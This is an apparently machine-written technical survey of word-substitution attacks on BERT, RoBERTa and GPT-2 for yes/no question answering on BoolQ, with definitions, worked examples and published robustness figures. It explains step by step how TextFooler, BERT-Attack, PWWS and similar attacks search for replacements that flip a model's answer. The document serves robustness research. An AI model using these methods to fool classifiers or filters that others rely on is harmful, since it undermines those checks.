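# Robustness of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-style models on yes/no question answering under word-substitution attacks

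## The task, the models and how robustness is measured

In yes/no question answering, a model reads a question and a passage of text, then answers "yes" or "no". A word-substitution attack automatically searches for word replacements that flip the model's answer without changing the correct answer. Researchers use these attacks to measure robustness. If a few synonyms are enough to turn a "yes" into a "no", then accuracy on ordinary test questions overstates how well the model reads.

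Most of the evidence concerns BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, language models that Google, Facebook and OpenAI released in 2018 and 2019. Published robustness figures vary widely, even between closely related models. Much of the variation comes from differences in which word replacements the attacks allow, how long they search, and whether anyone checked that the correct answer stayed the same.

### BoolQ

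The usual test bed is BoolQ, a dataset of about 16,000 real yes/no questions that Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019) built from anonymised Google queries. They kept queries that were long enough, began with one of 13 words such as "is", "did" or "can", and returned a Wikipedia page among the first five results. An annotator then judged whether the question was clear, looked for a passage on the page that answered it, and marked the answer. This gave 13,000 questions. The other 3,000 come from Natural Questions, a related Google dataset, and are all in the training set. BoolQ has 9,400 questions for training, 3,200 for development (checking a model while building it) and 3,200 for the final test. A typical question has 9 tokens (words or pieces of words) and a typical passage has 108.

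One of the questions is whether the San Jose Sharks have won a Stanley Cup. According to the passage, the team "advanced to the Stanley Cup finals once, losing to the Pittsburgh Penguins in 2016". The answer is "no", but the reader has to infer it from the team having lost its only final. Clark and colleagues found that fewer than 40% of the questions they examined could be answered by spotting a paraphrase, and the rest needed some inference of this kind.

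An attack is a fair test only if its substitutions are label-preserving, meaning that the correct answer stays the same for a human reader. In the same example, replacing "advanced" with "progressed" meets this condition, but replacing "losing to" with "facing" removes the information needed to answer the question.

The answer is "yes" for 62.31% of the training set. The commonly quoted human accuracy of 90% comes from a small check in which three of the dataset's authors relabelled 110 random examples, agreed on an answer for each, and compared their answers with the original annotations. Of the 11 mismatches, six were debatable questions and five were annotator errors. So perhaps one label in ten is open to dispute even in the original, unattacked text.

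The first BERT baseline, from the same paper, scored 76.70% on the test set, and 80.43% when the researchers first trained it on MultiNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs labeled for whether one sentence follows from the other. Two years later, in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, Ivgi and Berant (2021) started from a RoBERTa-large model that scored 84.5% on the development set.

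### From text to a yes or a no

All three models are transformers, networks that represent each token as a vector and use a mechanism called self-attention to update it, layer by layer, with information from other tokens. Developers first pretrain the models on large amounts of unlabelled text. They then fine-tune them, which means training them further on labelled examples of one task, in this case BoolQ's questions, passages and answers.

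BERT takes the question and the passage as a single sequence. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) put a special classification token first, followed by the first text, a separator token and the second text. Each token's starting vector is the sum of three learned vectors, which represent the token itself, its position and which of the two texts it belongs to. The model then updates each token's vector using the tokens on both sides of it. Changing a word in the passage can therefore alter the vectors of the question words and of the classification token, which the model uses to choose its answer.

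Call that token's final vector $C$, with $H$ numbers in it (768 in the smaller BERT-base, 1,024 in BERT-large). Fine-tuning adds a classification head, a small new layer with a weight matrix $W$ of size $2 \times H$, and the model's output is

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(C W^{\top}),$$

two probabilities that add up to one, say 0.8 for "yes" and 0.2 for "no". The larger one decides the answer. In BERT-base the head has only 1,536 weights, all starting from random values, against 110 million in the pretrained model; fine-tuning adjusts all of them together. The whole computation takes a single forward pass, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes in its account of this design, and that matters for attacks because each trial of an altered text costs one such pass.

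RoBERTa has essentially the same architecture as BERT and also uses context from both directions. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) mostly changed the pretraining. Both models learn by predicting masked words from the surrounding text, but RoBERTa trained for longer, in bigger batches, on over 160GB of text against BERT's 16GB, and with a new choice of masked words each time a text was repeated. Liu and colleagues also dropped BERT's second training task, predicting whether one passage followed another in the original document.

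Two smaller differences between BERT and RoBERTa are relevant to word substitution. RoBERTa has a vocabulary of about 50,000 word pieces and BERT has 30,000, so the two models may split an unusual synonym into different fragments. RoBERTa's usual head is also larger than BERT's. *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust* (Raman, Maini et al., 2023) describes it as two layers, the first of which is a 768 by 768 matrix that adds roughly 590,000 randomly initialized weights between the pretrained network and the answer.

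GPT-2 was pretrained to predict the next word, and each token can attend only to the tokens before it, as Hugging Face's documentation page *GPT-2* explains. A classification token at the front would be useless because it couldn't receive information from the text after it. The classifier version in vLLM, a software library for running language models, instead applies its scoring layer to the last token, the only one with access to the full input. The order of the question and passage also matters. If the question comes first, GPT-2 can use it to interpret the passage, but it processes the question without access to the passage.

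Devlin and colleagues argued that restricting a model to reading left to right could be very harmful for tasks like question answering. Early BoolQ results fit that claim. GPT, the predecessor of GPT-2, averaged 72.87% on the development set, while BERT-large averaged 76.90%. But BERT-large also had twice as many layers and was trained on several times more text, so reading direction is one of several possible causes of the gap.

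### What counts as an attack

Let $A$ be a model, $x$ an input (question plus passage) and $y$ the correct answer. The attack space $S(x)$ is the set of all altered texts that the attack's rules allow for $x$. An adversarial example is then a text $x'$ with

$$x' \in S(x) \quad \text{and} \quad A(x') \neq y,$$

where the model was right to begin with, $A(x) = y$. The model is robust at $x$ if it answers $x$ correctly and $S(x)$ contains no adversarial example. This is in substance the definition that Ivgi and Berant use.

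The definition compares the model's answer to the altered text with $y$, the correct answer to the *original* text. This is fair only if every text in $S(x)$ is label-preserving, which the definition does not guarantee. A typical rule lets the attack replace up to 10% or 20% of the words with entries from a synonym list, with an automatic filter to reject replacements that do not fit the sentence. Whether such a filter works has to be tested. If it accepts "facing" in the Sharks example, the attack may be counted as successful even though the model responded sensibly to a passage whose meaning had changed.

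Attacks also differ in how much access they have to the model. Some use only its output probabilities. They replace a word, run the model, and check whether the probability of the correct answer fell. With two possible answers, the model's answer becomes wrong once that probability drops below one half. The query budget, which is the number of times an attack may run the model on one example, limits these attacks. They don't need access to the model's internals, so the same attack works on BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2.

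In other attacks, usually called "white-box", the attacker has the model's weights and uses gradients to compute how the model's error would respond to a tiny change in each input vector. This gives information about every word at once. It is a large advantage with images, where a slightly altered pixel is still a pixel, but a slightly altered word vector usually corresponds to no word. Ivgi and Berant list two further problems. A replacement may split into a different number of word pieces than the original, which breaks the calculation, and the resulting texts can be noisy enough to change the correct answer. However, they also mention a gradient-based method from 2021 that handles discrete text efficiently.

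### Three numbers and a bound

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test examples that the model answers correctly. Robust accuracy, or accuracy under attack, is the share that it still answers correctly after the attack has tried to flip them; examples that the model got wrong from the start count as failures here too. Attack success rate is the share of originally correct answers that the attack flips. As long as all three refer to the same examples, any two of them give the third:

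$$\text{success rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{robust accuracy}}{\text{clean accuracy}}.$$

A RoBERTa-base model from Raman and colleagues has 80.6% clean accuracy and 28.2% robust accuracy. Out of 1,000 questions, it answers 806 correctly, and 282 of those answers stay correct under attack. The attack flips the other 524, which is 65% of the correct answers ($1 - 28.2/80.6$).

The conversion is useful whenever papers report different metrics, because attack success rate and robust accuracy can rank models in opposite orders. If a model has 90% clean accuracy and 45% robust accuracy, the attack success rate is 50%. For a model with 60% clean accuracy and 36% robust accuracy, it is only 40%. The second model looks more robust by success rate, but it answers fewer questions correctly under attack.

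Nobody can measure robust accuracy in the strict sense on BoolQ, because that would require running the model on every text in $S(x)$. Ivgi and Berant count about 39 replaceable words in an average BoolQ passage, with 3.6 synonyms each, and estimate the attack space at $3.64 \times 10^{25}$ texts. That estimate seems to include every combination of replacements. With their own limit of a tenth of the words, the same averages give a number closer to $10^{14}$. Their query budget for testing a model is 2,000.

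An attack tests only a small part of the space of possible substitutions. A flipped answer proves that the model is not robust at that example, but when the search fails, the example is counted as robust even though an untried text might have flipped the answer. Every published robust accuracy of this kind is therefore an upper bound on the true value for its attack space, and a better or longer search can lower it but not raise it. Ivgi and Berant tighten the bound by running two different attacks on each example and counting it as robust only if both fail. Methods that certify robustness would give a lower bound, but according to Ivgi and Berant, the certified bounds become too loose to be practical when computed through a transformer's many layers.

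The bound holds only relative to $S(x)$. Measured robustness is too high when the search is short and too low when the rules allow replacements that change the correct label. A single published figure can contain both errors, and readers can't determine the size of either from the figure alone.

### A model that always answers "yes"

A model that ignores its input and always answers "yes" has a clean accuracy on BoolQ equal to the share of "yes" answers, which Clark and colleagues give as 62.17% for the development set and 62.31% for the test set. Because no word replacement can change its output, its robust accuracy is also 62% against any attack with any budget, and the attack success rate is zero. The RoBERTa-base model's robust accuracy of 28.2% is less than half that of the always-"yes" model.

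None of the papers named so far makes this comparison, which is inferred from the definitions and the label counts. It is rough because studies usually attack about 1,000 questions, and the share of "yes" answers in a random sample of that size has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The comparison does not show that the constant answer is a better question-answering system or that RoBERTa has learned nothing, since RoBERTa-base is 18 points ahead without an attack. An attack searches each question separately for word substitutions that make the model answer wrongly, and no substitution can change a constant answer.

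The comparison does show that robust accuracy rewards any insensitivity to changes in the input, even when it is useless. The always-yes model would keep its 62% even if the attack rewrote passages so that the true answer became "no", because the metric still uses the original label. Similarly, a BERT-large model that Clark and colleagues trained on the questions alone reached 64.48% on the development set, and it would lose no accuracy under an attack that alters only the passage, as Ivgi and Berant's does.

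A robust accuracy somewhat above 62% therefore does not prove that a model reads the passage, and it should be reported alongside the clean accuracy. In tests by Raman and colleagues, GPT-2 with a classification head reached only 61.0% clean accuracy on BoolQ, about what a model would get by giving the same answer to every question. GPT-2 does not do this, since attacks flip many of its answers, but it showed little successful reading for an attack to disrupt.

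## How the attacks choose and replace words

A word-substitution attack consists of a goal, a source of replacement words, filters that reject some replacements, and a search order. TextAttack, the software library Raman and colleagues used for their tests, builds attacks from these four parts, so a researcher can change one and keep the rest.

An attack's goal is the condition it must meet to succeed. On a task with many labels, the attacker can aim for any wrong label or for a particular one. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so the two goals are the same.

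The source supplies possible replacements for a word, and the filters remove those that look ungrammatical or seem to change the meaning. The source, the filters and any cap on the number of replaced words define the attack space $S(x)$. The search order only determines which texts in that space the attack tries, and therefore how tight its upper bound on robust accuracy is. Two attacks with different sources or filters measure robustness to different changes, so the attack that gives the lower accuracy does not necessarily have the better search.

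### TextFooler step by step

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler to attack models that classify text or judge whether one sentence follows from another. Both BoolQ studies discussed so far use it. It needs only the model's output probabilities.

It begins by ranking the words. Let $X$ be the text, $Y$ the correct answer and $F_Y(X)$ the probability that the model gives to $Y$. TextFooler deletes each word $w_i$ in turn, runs the model on the shortened text $X_{\setminus w_i}$, and records the drop:

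$$I_{w_i} = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w_i}).$$

If the deletion changes the model's answer, the score also includes the rise in the new answer's probability. With only "yes" and "no", this rise equals the drop in the original answer's probability, so the score is twice the drop. Words whose deletion flips the answer therefore rank highest. After the ranking, TextFooler discards stop words such as "the" and "when", because replacing them often ruins the grammar.

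It then takes the highest-ranked word and looks for replacements among word vectors, lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. Ordinary word vectors are a poor thesaurus, since opposites occur in similar sentences. Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TextBugger*, give the example of "worst" and "better", which lie close together in a popular set of vectors called word2vec. TextFooler uses counter-fitted vectors instead, which their developers adjusted with lists of synonyms and antonyms to pull the former together and push the latter apart. Closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors,

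$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert},$$

which is 1 when they point the same way. TextFooler collects up to 50 of the nearest words, as long as their cosine with the original is above 0.7. Jin and colleagues chose both numbers by trial: more neighbours or a lower threshold would give the attack more options but worse synonyms.

TextFooler then applies two filters. The first keeps only candidates with the same part of speech as the original word. The second puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and measures how similar the new text is to the old, using the Universal Sentence Encoder, a Google model that turns a sentence into a vector. Candidates that score below a threshold are dropped. Jin and colleagues give no value for this threshold; Raman and colleagues used 0.84. Jin and colleagues write that the new text is compared with the original, but their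 pseudocode compares it with the latest altered version. Under the pseudocode, a series of small changes could each pass the filter while the text drifts far from the original.

TextFooler now runs the model once for each remaining candidate. If any candidates flip the answer, it picks the one with the highest sentence similarity and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that most lowers the probability of the correct answer, if any does, and moves on to the next word in the ranking. This search is greedy because it never undoes a replacement. The attack fails if it reaches the end of the list without a flip. The original version does not limit the number of replaced words or queries.

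Jin and colleagues tested how much the ranking and the sentence filter matter by removing each from an attack on a BERT model that classified short film reviews with 86.0% accuracy. The full attack reduced accuracy to 11.5%. When they replaced the same share of words but chose them at random, accuracy was still 68.3%, so most of the attack's strength on these reviews came from choosing which words to replace. Without the sentence filter, accuracy fell to 6.2%, partly because the attack could then use replacements that readers would not accept. In one review, the filtered attack changed "melrose place" to "melrose spot", and the unfiltered one changed it to "melrose mise".

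### A worked example

This example and its numbers are invented. The question is "is the museum open on Sundays", and the passage is "The museum regularly welcomes visitors throughout the entire week". The model assigns a probability of 0.90 to "yes", the correct answer. Suppose the attack can change only the passage, and three replacement candidates per word pass the filters.

| Step | Queries | Result |
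|---|---|---|
| Run the model on the original text | 1 | P(yes) = 0.90 |
| Delete each of the nine passage words in turn | 9 | largest drops: "entire" (0.35) and "welcomes" (0.20) |
| Try three replacements for "entire" | 3 | "whole" is best, P(yes) = 0.72 |
| Keep "whole" and try three replacements for "welcomes" | 3 | "greets" gives P(yes) = 0.46 |

At 0.46 the answer flips to "no" and the attack stops after $1 + 9 + 3 + 3 = 16$ queries. The altered passage reads "The museum regularly greets visitors throughout the whole week". A human reader would still answer "yes", so the flip is an error by the model. TextFooler removes stop words only after the ranking, so it uses two of the nine deletion queries on "the", which it will never replace.

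Deleting "entire" lowers P(yes) from 0.90 to 0.55. The model still answers "yes", so the importance score is the drop, 0.35. If P(yes) had fallen to 0.45, the answer would have changed to "no" and the score would have been twice the drop, $2 \times 0.45 = 0.90$.

The ranking only estimates which replacements will work. "Entire" came first, but its best synonym lowered the probability by 0.18, while "greets" lowered it by 0.26. Deleting a word removes its information from the passage, whereas a good synonym changes only the wording, so a model can depend heavily on a word and still give the same answer when any of its synonyms replaces it.

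The outcome of this example also depends on the cap on replacements. Under Ivgi and Berant's limit of a tenth of the words, rounded up, the attack could replace only one of the nine words. The search would end with "whole" at 0.72, and the model would count as robust on this question.

Attacking a real passage takes many more queries. In the tests by Jin and colleagues, TextFooler used between two and eight queries per word. Ivgi and Berant count about 98 words in an average BoolQ passage, so attacking one at that rate would take roughly 200 to 800 queries.

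### Attacks that change the source or the search

Other attacks keep the goal and change one or more of the other three parts.

| Attack | Source of replacements | Filters | Search order |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 50 nearest counter-fitted vectors | part of speech, sentence similarity | rank by deletion, then greedy |
| TextBugger, word-only | 5 nearest vectors | sentence similarity | rank by deletion, then greedy |
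| BERT-Attack | BERT's predictions for the unmasked text | stop words; antonyms in sentiment tasks only | rank by masking, then greedy |
| BAE, replacement version | BERT's predictions for a masked word | part of speech, sentence similarity | rank by deletion, then greedy |
| PWWS | WordNet synonyms | no check on the whole sentence | rank by saliency and best synonym, then greedy |
| Genetic attack | nearest counter-fitted vectors | language-model score | evolving population of texts |
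| Gradient-based attacks | often the model's whole vocabulary | vary | estimate from gradients |

The original TextBugger, by Li, Ji and colleagues, edited characters as well as replacing words. It could insert a space into a word, delete a letter, swap two letters, exchange a letter for one that looks similar, or replace the whole word with one of its five nearest neighbours. It tried all five types of edit and kept the one that most reduced the model's confidence in the original label. To save queries on long documents, it first ran the model on each sentence separately and began with the sentences that most strongly supported that label.

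Raman and colleagues used only TextBugger's word replacement, with counter-fitted vectors in place of the original ones. This version is close to TextFooler with a tenth of the candidates and no part-of-speech filter. The smaller candidate set makes the attack weaker, so the same model should have higher robust accuracy under TextBugger than under TextFooler.

BERT-Attack and BAE take their candidate words from a masked language model, usually pretrained BERT. Unlike a word's vector neighbours, which are the same in every sentence, these candidates can suit the context. The two attacks query the model in different ways.

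Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, feed BERT the original text without masking any words and take the $K$ most probable tokens at each position as candidates. They argue that masking a word would lose its meaning. For example, if "cat" were masked in "I like the cat", BERT could just as well suggest "dog". One pass of BERT produces candidates for every position. Rare words are harder to replace because BERT splits them into several pieces. A word of $t$ pieces has $K^t$ possible combinations, which is 1,000 for three pieces with ten candidates each. BERT-Attack ranks these combinations by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, and keeps the $K$ with the lowest perplexity. To find vulnerable words, it replaces each word in turn with BERT's mask token instead of deleting it.

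BAE (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) masks the word to be replaced in the latest altered text, so later candidates take account of earlier replacements. Masking makes filters essential because, as Garg and Ramakrishnan point out, BERT may well predict "bad" for "good" in "the food was good". BAE keeps the 50 most probable tokens, then requires the same part of speech and a sentence similarity of at least 0.8. Other versions of BAE also insert new words, so they fall outside word substitution.

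The similarity filter is the main protection against such reversals, but it is imperfect. BERT-Attack relies on it even less. BERT-Attack removes known antonyms in sentiment tasks but not in others, and the BERT-Attack paper reports that some candidates are antonyms or irrelevant words. In the museum passage, "rarely" fits in place of "regularly" but changes what the passage implies about Sundays.

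Context-aware candidates do not always make an attack stronger. Garg and Ramakrishnan found that TextFooler lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy more than the replacement version of BAE did on six of seven datasets. They suggest that words proposed by BERT may not disturb a classifier that started from the same BERT weights, which is plausible, but they did not test this separately. TextFooler also tends to choose rarer and odder synonyms, which could explain part of the difference.

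Masked-model attacks can also be slow, so Raman and colleagues limited BERT-Attack to 100 queries per example. The attack uses one query per word to rank the words. If those queries count towards the limit, almost none are left for trying replacements on a typical BoolQ passage, and high robust accuracy would be due more to the limit than to the model's robustness.

PWWS, short for probability weighted word saliency, is a 2019 attack by Ren and colleagues. Its candidates come from WordNet, a hand-built database that groups English words into sets of synonyms. It improves on the deletion ranking by also measuring what the synonyms do. For each word, PWWS finds the synonym that lowers the correct answer's probability most and records this drop, $\Delta P_i$. It also measures the word's saliency $S_i$, the drop when an "unknown word" marker takes its place. The score is

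$$H_i = \mathrm{softmax}(S)_i \cdot \Delta P_i,$$

where the softmax turns the saliencies into positive weights that add up to one. PWWS then replaces words in order of $H_i$ until the answer flips. A word that the model needs but whose synonyms are harmless gets a low $\Delta P_i$ and falls down the list. The price is that the attack has to try every synonym of every word before it makes its first replacement. With three synonyms for each of the six content words in the museum passage, this takes $1 + 9 + 18 = 28$ queries, compared with 16 for TextFooler's entire attack.

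The genetic attack, which Alzantot and colleagues published in 2018, maintains a population of altered texts instead of following the fixed ranking. In each generation, it scores the texts by how close they bring the model to the wrong answer and chooses pairs of parents, favoring those with high scores. A child text takes each word at random from one parent or the other, then gets one more replacement. The attack stops when a text flips the answer or it reaches the limit on generations. Combining two parents lets the attack find replacements that work together, even if none of them looks promising at the start.

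Such a search takes many queries. With the settings that Ivgi and Berant took from the original, 20 texts and up to 100 generations, trying $k$ synonyms for each new replacement can take about $100 \times 20 \times (k+1)$ queries, or 10,000 for $k = 4$. To stay within their query limit, they stored earlier results so that no text ran through the model twice. They also had to add a step that randomly reverses replacements when a child exceeds the cap, because combining two parents can produce more changes than either had.

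Li, Ma and colleagues compared three attacks on BERT using long film reviews. The genetic attack reduced accuracy to 45.7% with an average of 6,493 queries, TextFooler to 13.6% with 1,134, and BERT-Attack to 11.4% with 454. These results don't isolate the effect of the search method, because the attacks also differ in their sources of replacement words and their filters, and the genetic attack ran on only 50 of these reviews, while the others ran on 1,000. A fair test would hold the attack space fixed, as Ivgi and Berant do for their best-first search, which can return to a replacement that a greedy search has passed over.

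### Gradients and word pieces

White-box attacks can use gradients to estimate the effect of a replacement before trying it. Let $L$ be the model's loss, which grows as the probability of the correct answer falls, and let $e_w$ be the vector of the token $w$ at position $i$. The gradient $\nabla_{e_i} L$ gives the rate at which the loss changes as that vector moves. Replacing $w$ with another token $v$ moves the vector by $e_v - e_w$, so the estimated change in loss is

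$$\Delta L \approx (e_v - e_w) \cdot \nabla_{e_i} L.$$

One forward and one backward pass supply the gradients for all positions. After that, estimating a candidate's score takes one dot product instead of a query to the model. HotFlip, a 2018 attack by Ebrahimi and colleagues, uses this estimate. The white-box version of TextBugger uses gradients only to rank the words, then tests actual replacements.

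The estimate is accurate for tiny movements but can be wrong over the larger distance between two words. Some attacks move the vector in the direction of the gradient and then pick the nearest real word, which can lie in a different direction. In tests by Li, Ji and colleagues on an LSTM, an older type of network, one such attack flipped the model's classification of 31.5% of the film reviews it had originally got right, compared with 86.7% for TextBugger. Part of this gap is due to the misspellings that TextBugger was allowed to use, so the gap overstates the weakness of gradients.

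That LSTM had one vector for each whole word, but BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 work with word pieces. Suppose a model's vocabulary contains "welcomes" as a single piece but splits "greets" into "greet" and "s". Replacing "welcomes" with "greets" then adds a piece and moves "visitors" and every word after it one position to the right. The formula compares one vector with another at a single position, so it accounts for neither change. The attack could run the model on the new text to measure the effect, but that would require the queries the formula was meant to avoid.

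An attacker can restrict the search to replacements with the same number of pieces as the original word. This makes the formula usable again but excludes good synonyms that split into a different number of pieces. BERT and RoBERTa also split words differently, so the same synonym list would give each model a different set of allowed replacements, and their robust accuracies would no longer be comparable. Alternatively, the attack can change pieces individually, but this may produce strings that are not words. Query-based attacks avoid these problems because they edit the text and let the model split it again.

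The 2021 method by Guo and colleagues, which Ivgi and Berant mention, handles the jump between words differently. It gives every possible token at a position a probability and feeds the model a mixture of the tokens' vectors, weighted by those probabilities. The probabilities can change smoothly, so the attack can adjust them by following the gradient and then draw actual tokens at the end. But it still replaces one token with one token, so it does not solve the problem of words that split into different numbers of tokens.

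### When the input has two parts

The attacks above were mostly designed for a single text, such as a film review. For BoolQ, the rules also have to specify whether an attack may change the question, the passage or both.

Tests on sentence pairs suggest that this choice matters a great deal. In MultiNLI, a model reads a premise and a shorter hypothesis and decides whether the second follows from the first. Li, Ma and colleagues attacked the two sentences separately. TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy from 85.1% to 9.6% by changing the hypothesis and to 25.3% by changing the premise. Each word carries more of the meaning in a short sentence, so replacing one is more likely to change the model's answer, but also more likely to change the correct label. These accuracies do not separate the two effects.

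A BoolQ question is about as short as a hypothesis. Changing "open" or "Sundays" in the museum question would probably make it a different question. The sentence filter gives little protection against such changes, since Jin and colleagues found the Universal Sentence Encoder less sensitive to changes of meaning in short texts. Replacing one word in a hundred-word passage also barely changes the passage's vector, even when the answer depends on that word, so Ivgi and Berant compare only a window of 15 words around each replacement.

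When an attack changes only the passage, it can break the link between the passage and the question, a problem that does not arise with single texts. Ivgi and Berant found a clear case when they applied TextFooler's rules to BoolQ. The question was whether 1 is a prime factor of every number, and the passage stated that 1 has no prime factors. The attack replaced "prime" with "incipient", which removed the statement about prime factors, so a reader could no longer answer the question from the passage alone.

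The same thing can happen when an attack replaces "museum" with "gallery", a noun with a similar meaning. "The gallery regularly welcomes visitors throughout the entire week" is a good sentence, but the reader can no longer tell whether it is about the museum in the question. The filters miss this because they compare the passage only with its earlier version, not with the question. Li, Ma and colleagues suspect that the same mechanism made altered MultiNLI pairs hard for human judges, since the two sentences in a pair share many words.

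Ivgi and Berant respond by protecting the passage words that also appear in the question. They describe this rule as covering nouns, verbs and adjectives in the main text, but nouns, proper nouns, adverbs and adjectives in the appendix. Whether an attack may replace a repeated verb depends on which version their code follows. Raman and colleagues do not specify whether their attacks could change the question or the words it shares with the passage, so their figures may include flips of the "incipient" kind.

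The rule protects repeated words, but replacing other words can still remove information needed to answer the question. Changing "week" to "weekday" in the museum passage, for example, would remove the information about Sundays, although the question never mentions a week. Only human readers can establish how often this happens. The rule also treats all other words alike, regardless of which part of the passage answers the question. QA-Attack, a later method designed for question answering, addresses the choice of words more directly.

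## The same attacks run against BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2

Raman and colleagues attacked BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 on BoolQ with the same software and the same limits, so the attack setup does not explain differences between the models' scores. They mainly studied alternative ways of fine-tuning, but used the conventional method, which adds a new classification head to each pretrained model, as a baseline. The tests date from 2023, four to five years after the models' release, and all three models are far smaller than the GPT-style models of 2026.

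The researchers fine-tuned each model three times from different random seeds, for at most 20 passes over the training data, and kept the version with the best validation accuracy from each run. They then attacked a fixed set of 1,000 test examples with TextAttack and averaged the results of the three runs. On BoolQ, an attack could change at most 10% of the words.

TextFooler, the word-only TextBugger and BERT-Attack replace words. The fourth attack, from Pruthi and colleagues (2019), misspells words rather than replacing them, which helps to show whether a model's weakness is specific to synonyms. Raman and colleagues write in one appendix that they left the query budget unchanged. In another, they give the cap of 100 queries for BERT-Attack and one of 300 for misspellings, so TextFooler and TextBugger probably ran without a cap.

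### Could the attacks change the question?

Raman and colleagues list no protection for the question in either appendix, and TextAttack's defaults suggest there was none. According to its source code, the standard TextFooler attack protects part of a two-part input only when the parts are a premise and a hypothesis, and then it protects the premise. Raman and colleagues write that they changed no constraints except the limit on altered words, so if they ran the standard version, the attack could edit BoolQ questions.

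A question and its passage together average about 107 words, so the 10% limit allows roughly ten replacements, more than the number of words in a typical question. An attack could therefore replace every content word in the question and stay within the limit, as long as the result passed the sentence filter. Some of the flipped answers may be sensible because the attack changed the question's meaning.

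TextAttack's source code also differs from the published description of TextFooler. It sets the minimum cosine similarity between a word and its replacement at 0.5 instead of 0.7, because its developers concluded that the original code used 0.5. It also lets nouns and verbs replace each other. Raman and colleagues probably tested their models against a looser set of synonyms than the TextFooler paper describes.

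### Results for the three models

The table compares RoBERTa-base, BERT-base and GPT-2. For each attack, it gives the robust accuracy, followed in brackets by the attack success rate calculated from it. All values are percentages.

| Model | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack | Misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 80.6 | 28.2 (65) | 38.3 (52) | 48.1 (40) | 42.9 (47) |
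| BERT-base | 71.1 | 21.8 (69) | 36.8 (48) | 55.7 (22) | 55.1 (23) |
| GPT-2 | 61.0 | 20.2 (67) | 24.9 (59) | not tested | not tested |

The attacks follow different rules and, here, have different query caps, so differences between columns are weak evidence of which attack searches best. TextAttack's developers also advise against comparing its ready-made attacks directly. Comparisons within a column are safer.

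Under TextFooler, RoBERTa keeps the most correct answers, but the attack flips about two thirds of each model's correct answers. GPT-2 scores lower than RoBERTa mostly because its clean accuracy is lower. If GPT-2 had started at RoBERTa's 80.6% and lost the same share of correct answers as it actually did, it would have kept 26.7%, only 1.5 points less than RoBERTa. BERT's 21.8% is the least certain figure in the column, with a reported spread of 4.4 points across the three runs. Under TextBugger, BERT and RoBERTa score almost the same, and GPT-2 scores well below both.

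The order of BERT and RoBERTa reverses in the other two columns. BERT is 9.5 points behind RoBERTa before the attacks, but 7.6 points ahead under BERT-Attack and 12.2 points ahead under misspellings. These gaps are much larger than the spread across runs, which is about one point for each model.

Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest that words proposed by BERT do little to disturb a classifier built on BERT, which is one possible explanation. It would not explain the result for misspellings, which do not come from BERT. It also fits poorly with Raman and colleagues' results on the other tasks they tested, where RoBERTa keeps slightly more accuracy than BERT under BERT-Attack (70.3% against 68.7% on film reviews, and 79.1% against 78.1% on news topics).

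The query caps are another possible explanation, because BERT leads only in the two capped columns and BoolQ's long inputs use up queries quickly. But a cap that stops the search early protects both models' correct answers, and RoBERTa has more of them, so the caps could explain BERT's lead only if BERT needed more queries per flip. The published figures are not enough to check this. For now the reversal has no good explanation, and because of it even a single study under fixed rules gives no overall ranking of BERT and RoBERTa on BoolQ.

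GPT-2's figures have a different problem, which is that the conventional head evidently suited the model badly on this task. With that head, its clean accuracy was 61.0%, below the 67.0% that Raman and colleagues got from a RoBERTa network without pretraining. The same GPT-2 reached 72.5% when they fine-tuned it through a prompt.

The models are easier to compare on AG News, a news-topic dataset, because their accuracy before the attacks is similar, at 94.5% for RoBERTa and 93.7% for both BERT and GPT-2. Under TextFooler, accuracy falls to 42.9% for RoBERTa, 37.5% for BERT and 27.6% for GPT-2. The small differences in clean accuracy cannot explain much of that ordering. Under TextBugger, which has fewer synonyms to choose from, RoBERTa scores 61.8%, BERT 58.9% and GPT-2 58.2%, so GPT-2 does almost as well as BERT.

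These results don't isolate the effect of architecture. The models are probably close in size, at 110 to 124 million parameters if GPT-2 was the smallest version, but they were trained on different texts and split words differently. Their classification heads also differ, and RoBERTa became considerably more robust when Raman and colleagues removed the larger layer of its head.

Pretraining also has a large effect. Under TextFooler, a RoBERTa network with the same architecture but no pretraining kept only 14.8%, 13.4 points less than the pretrained one. That difference is bigger than the 8 points between RoBERTa and GPT-2.

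Raman and colleagues report each attack separately, so their figures also don't show how the models would perform in the worst case. The share of questions on which RoBERTa withstands all four attacks can't be higher than its lowest score, 28.2%. It is probably lower, because RoBERTa may withstand TextFooler on some questions but get them wrong when words are misspelled.

### BoolQ and four other tasks

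RoBERTa-base does worse on BoolQ than on the other four datasets in the study. The table shows its results under TextFooler.

| Task | Possible answers | Limit on changed words | Clean | Robust | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 2 | 10% | 80.6% | 28.2% | 65% |
| Film-review sentiment (SST-2) | 2 | 10% | 93.6% | 40.2% | 57% |
| News topics (AG News) | 4 | 30% | 94.5% | 42.9% | 55% |
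| Topic classification (DBPedia14) | 14 | 10% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 55% |
| Paraphrase detection (MRPC) | 2 | 10% | 87.9% | 41.5% | 53% |

BoolQ also has the lowest robust accuracy under the other three attacks. All three word-substitution attacks flip the largest share of correct answers on BoolQ, but misspellings flip a larger share on film reviews (52%) than on BoolQ (47%). So the model's particular vulnerability on BoolQ is to word substitution.

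RoBERTa's robust accuracy is 14.7 points lower on BoolQ than on news topics, partly because its accuracy is lower before any attack. If TextFooler had flipped the same share of correct answers on both, RoBERTa's robust accuracy on BoolQ would have been 36.6%. The lower starting accuracy therefore accounts for about 6 points of the gap, and TextFooler's higher success rate on BoolQ accounts for the remaining 8.

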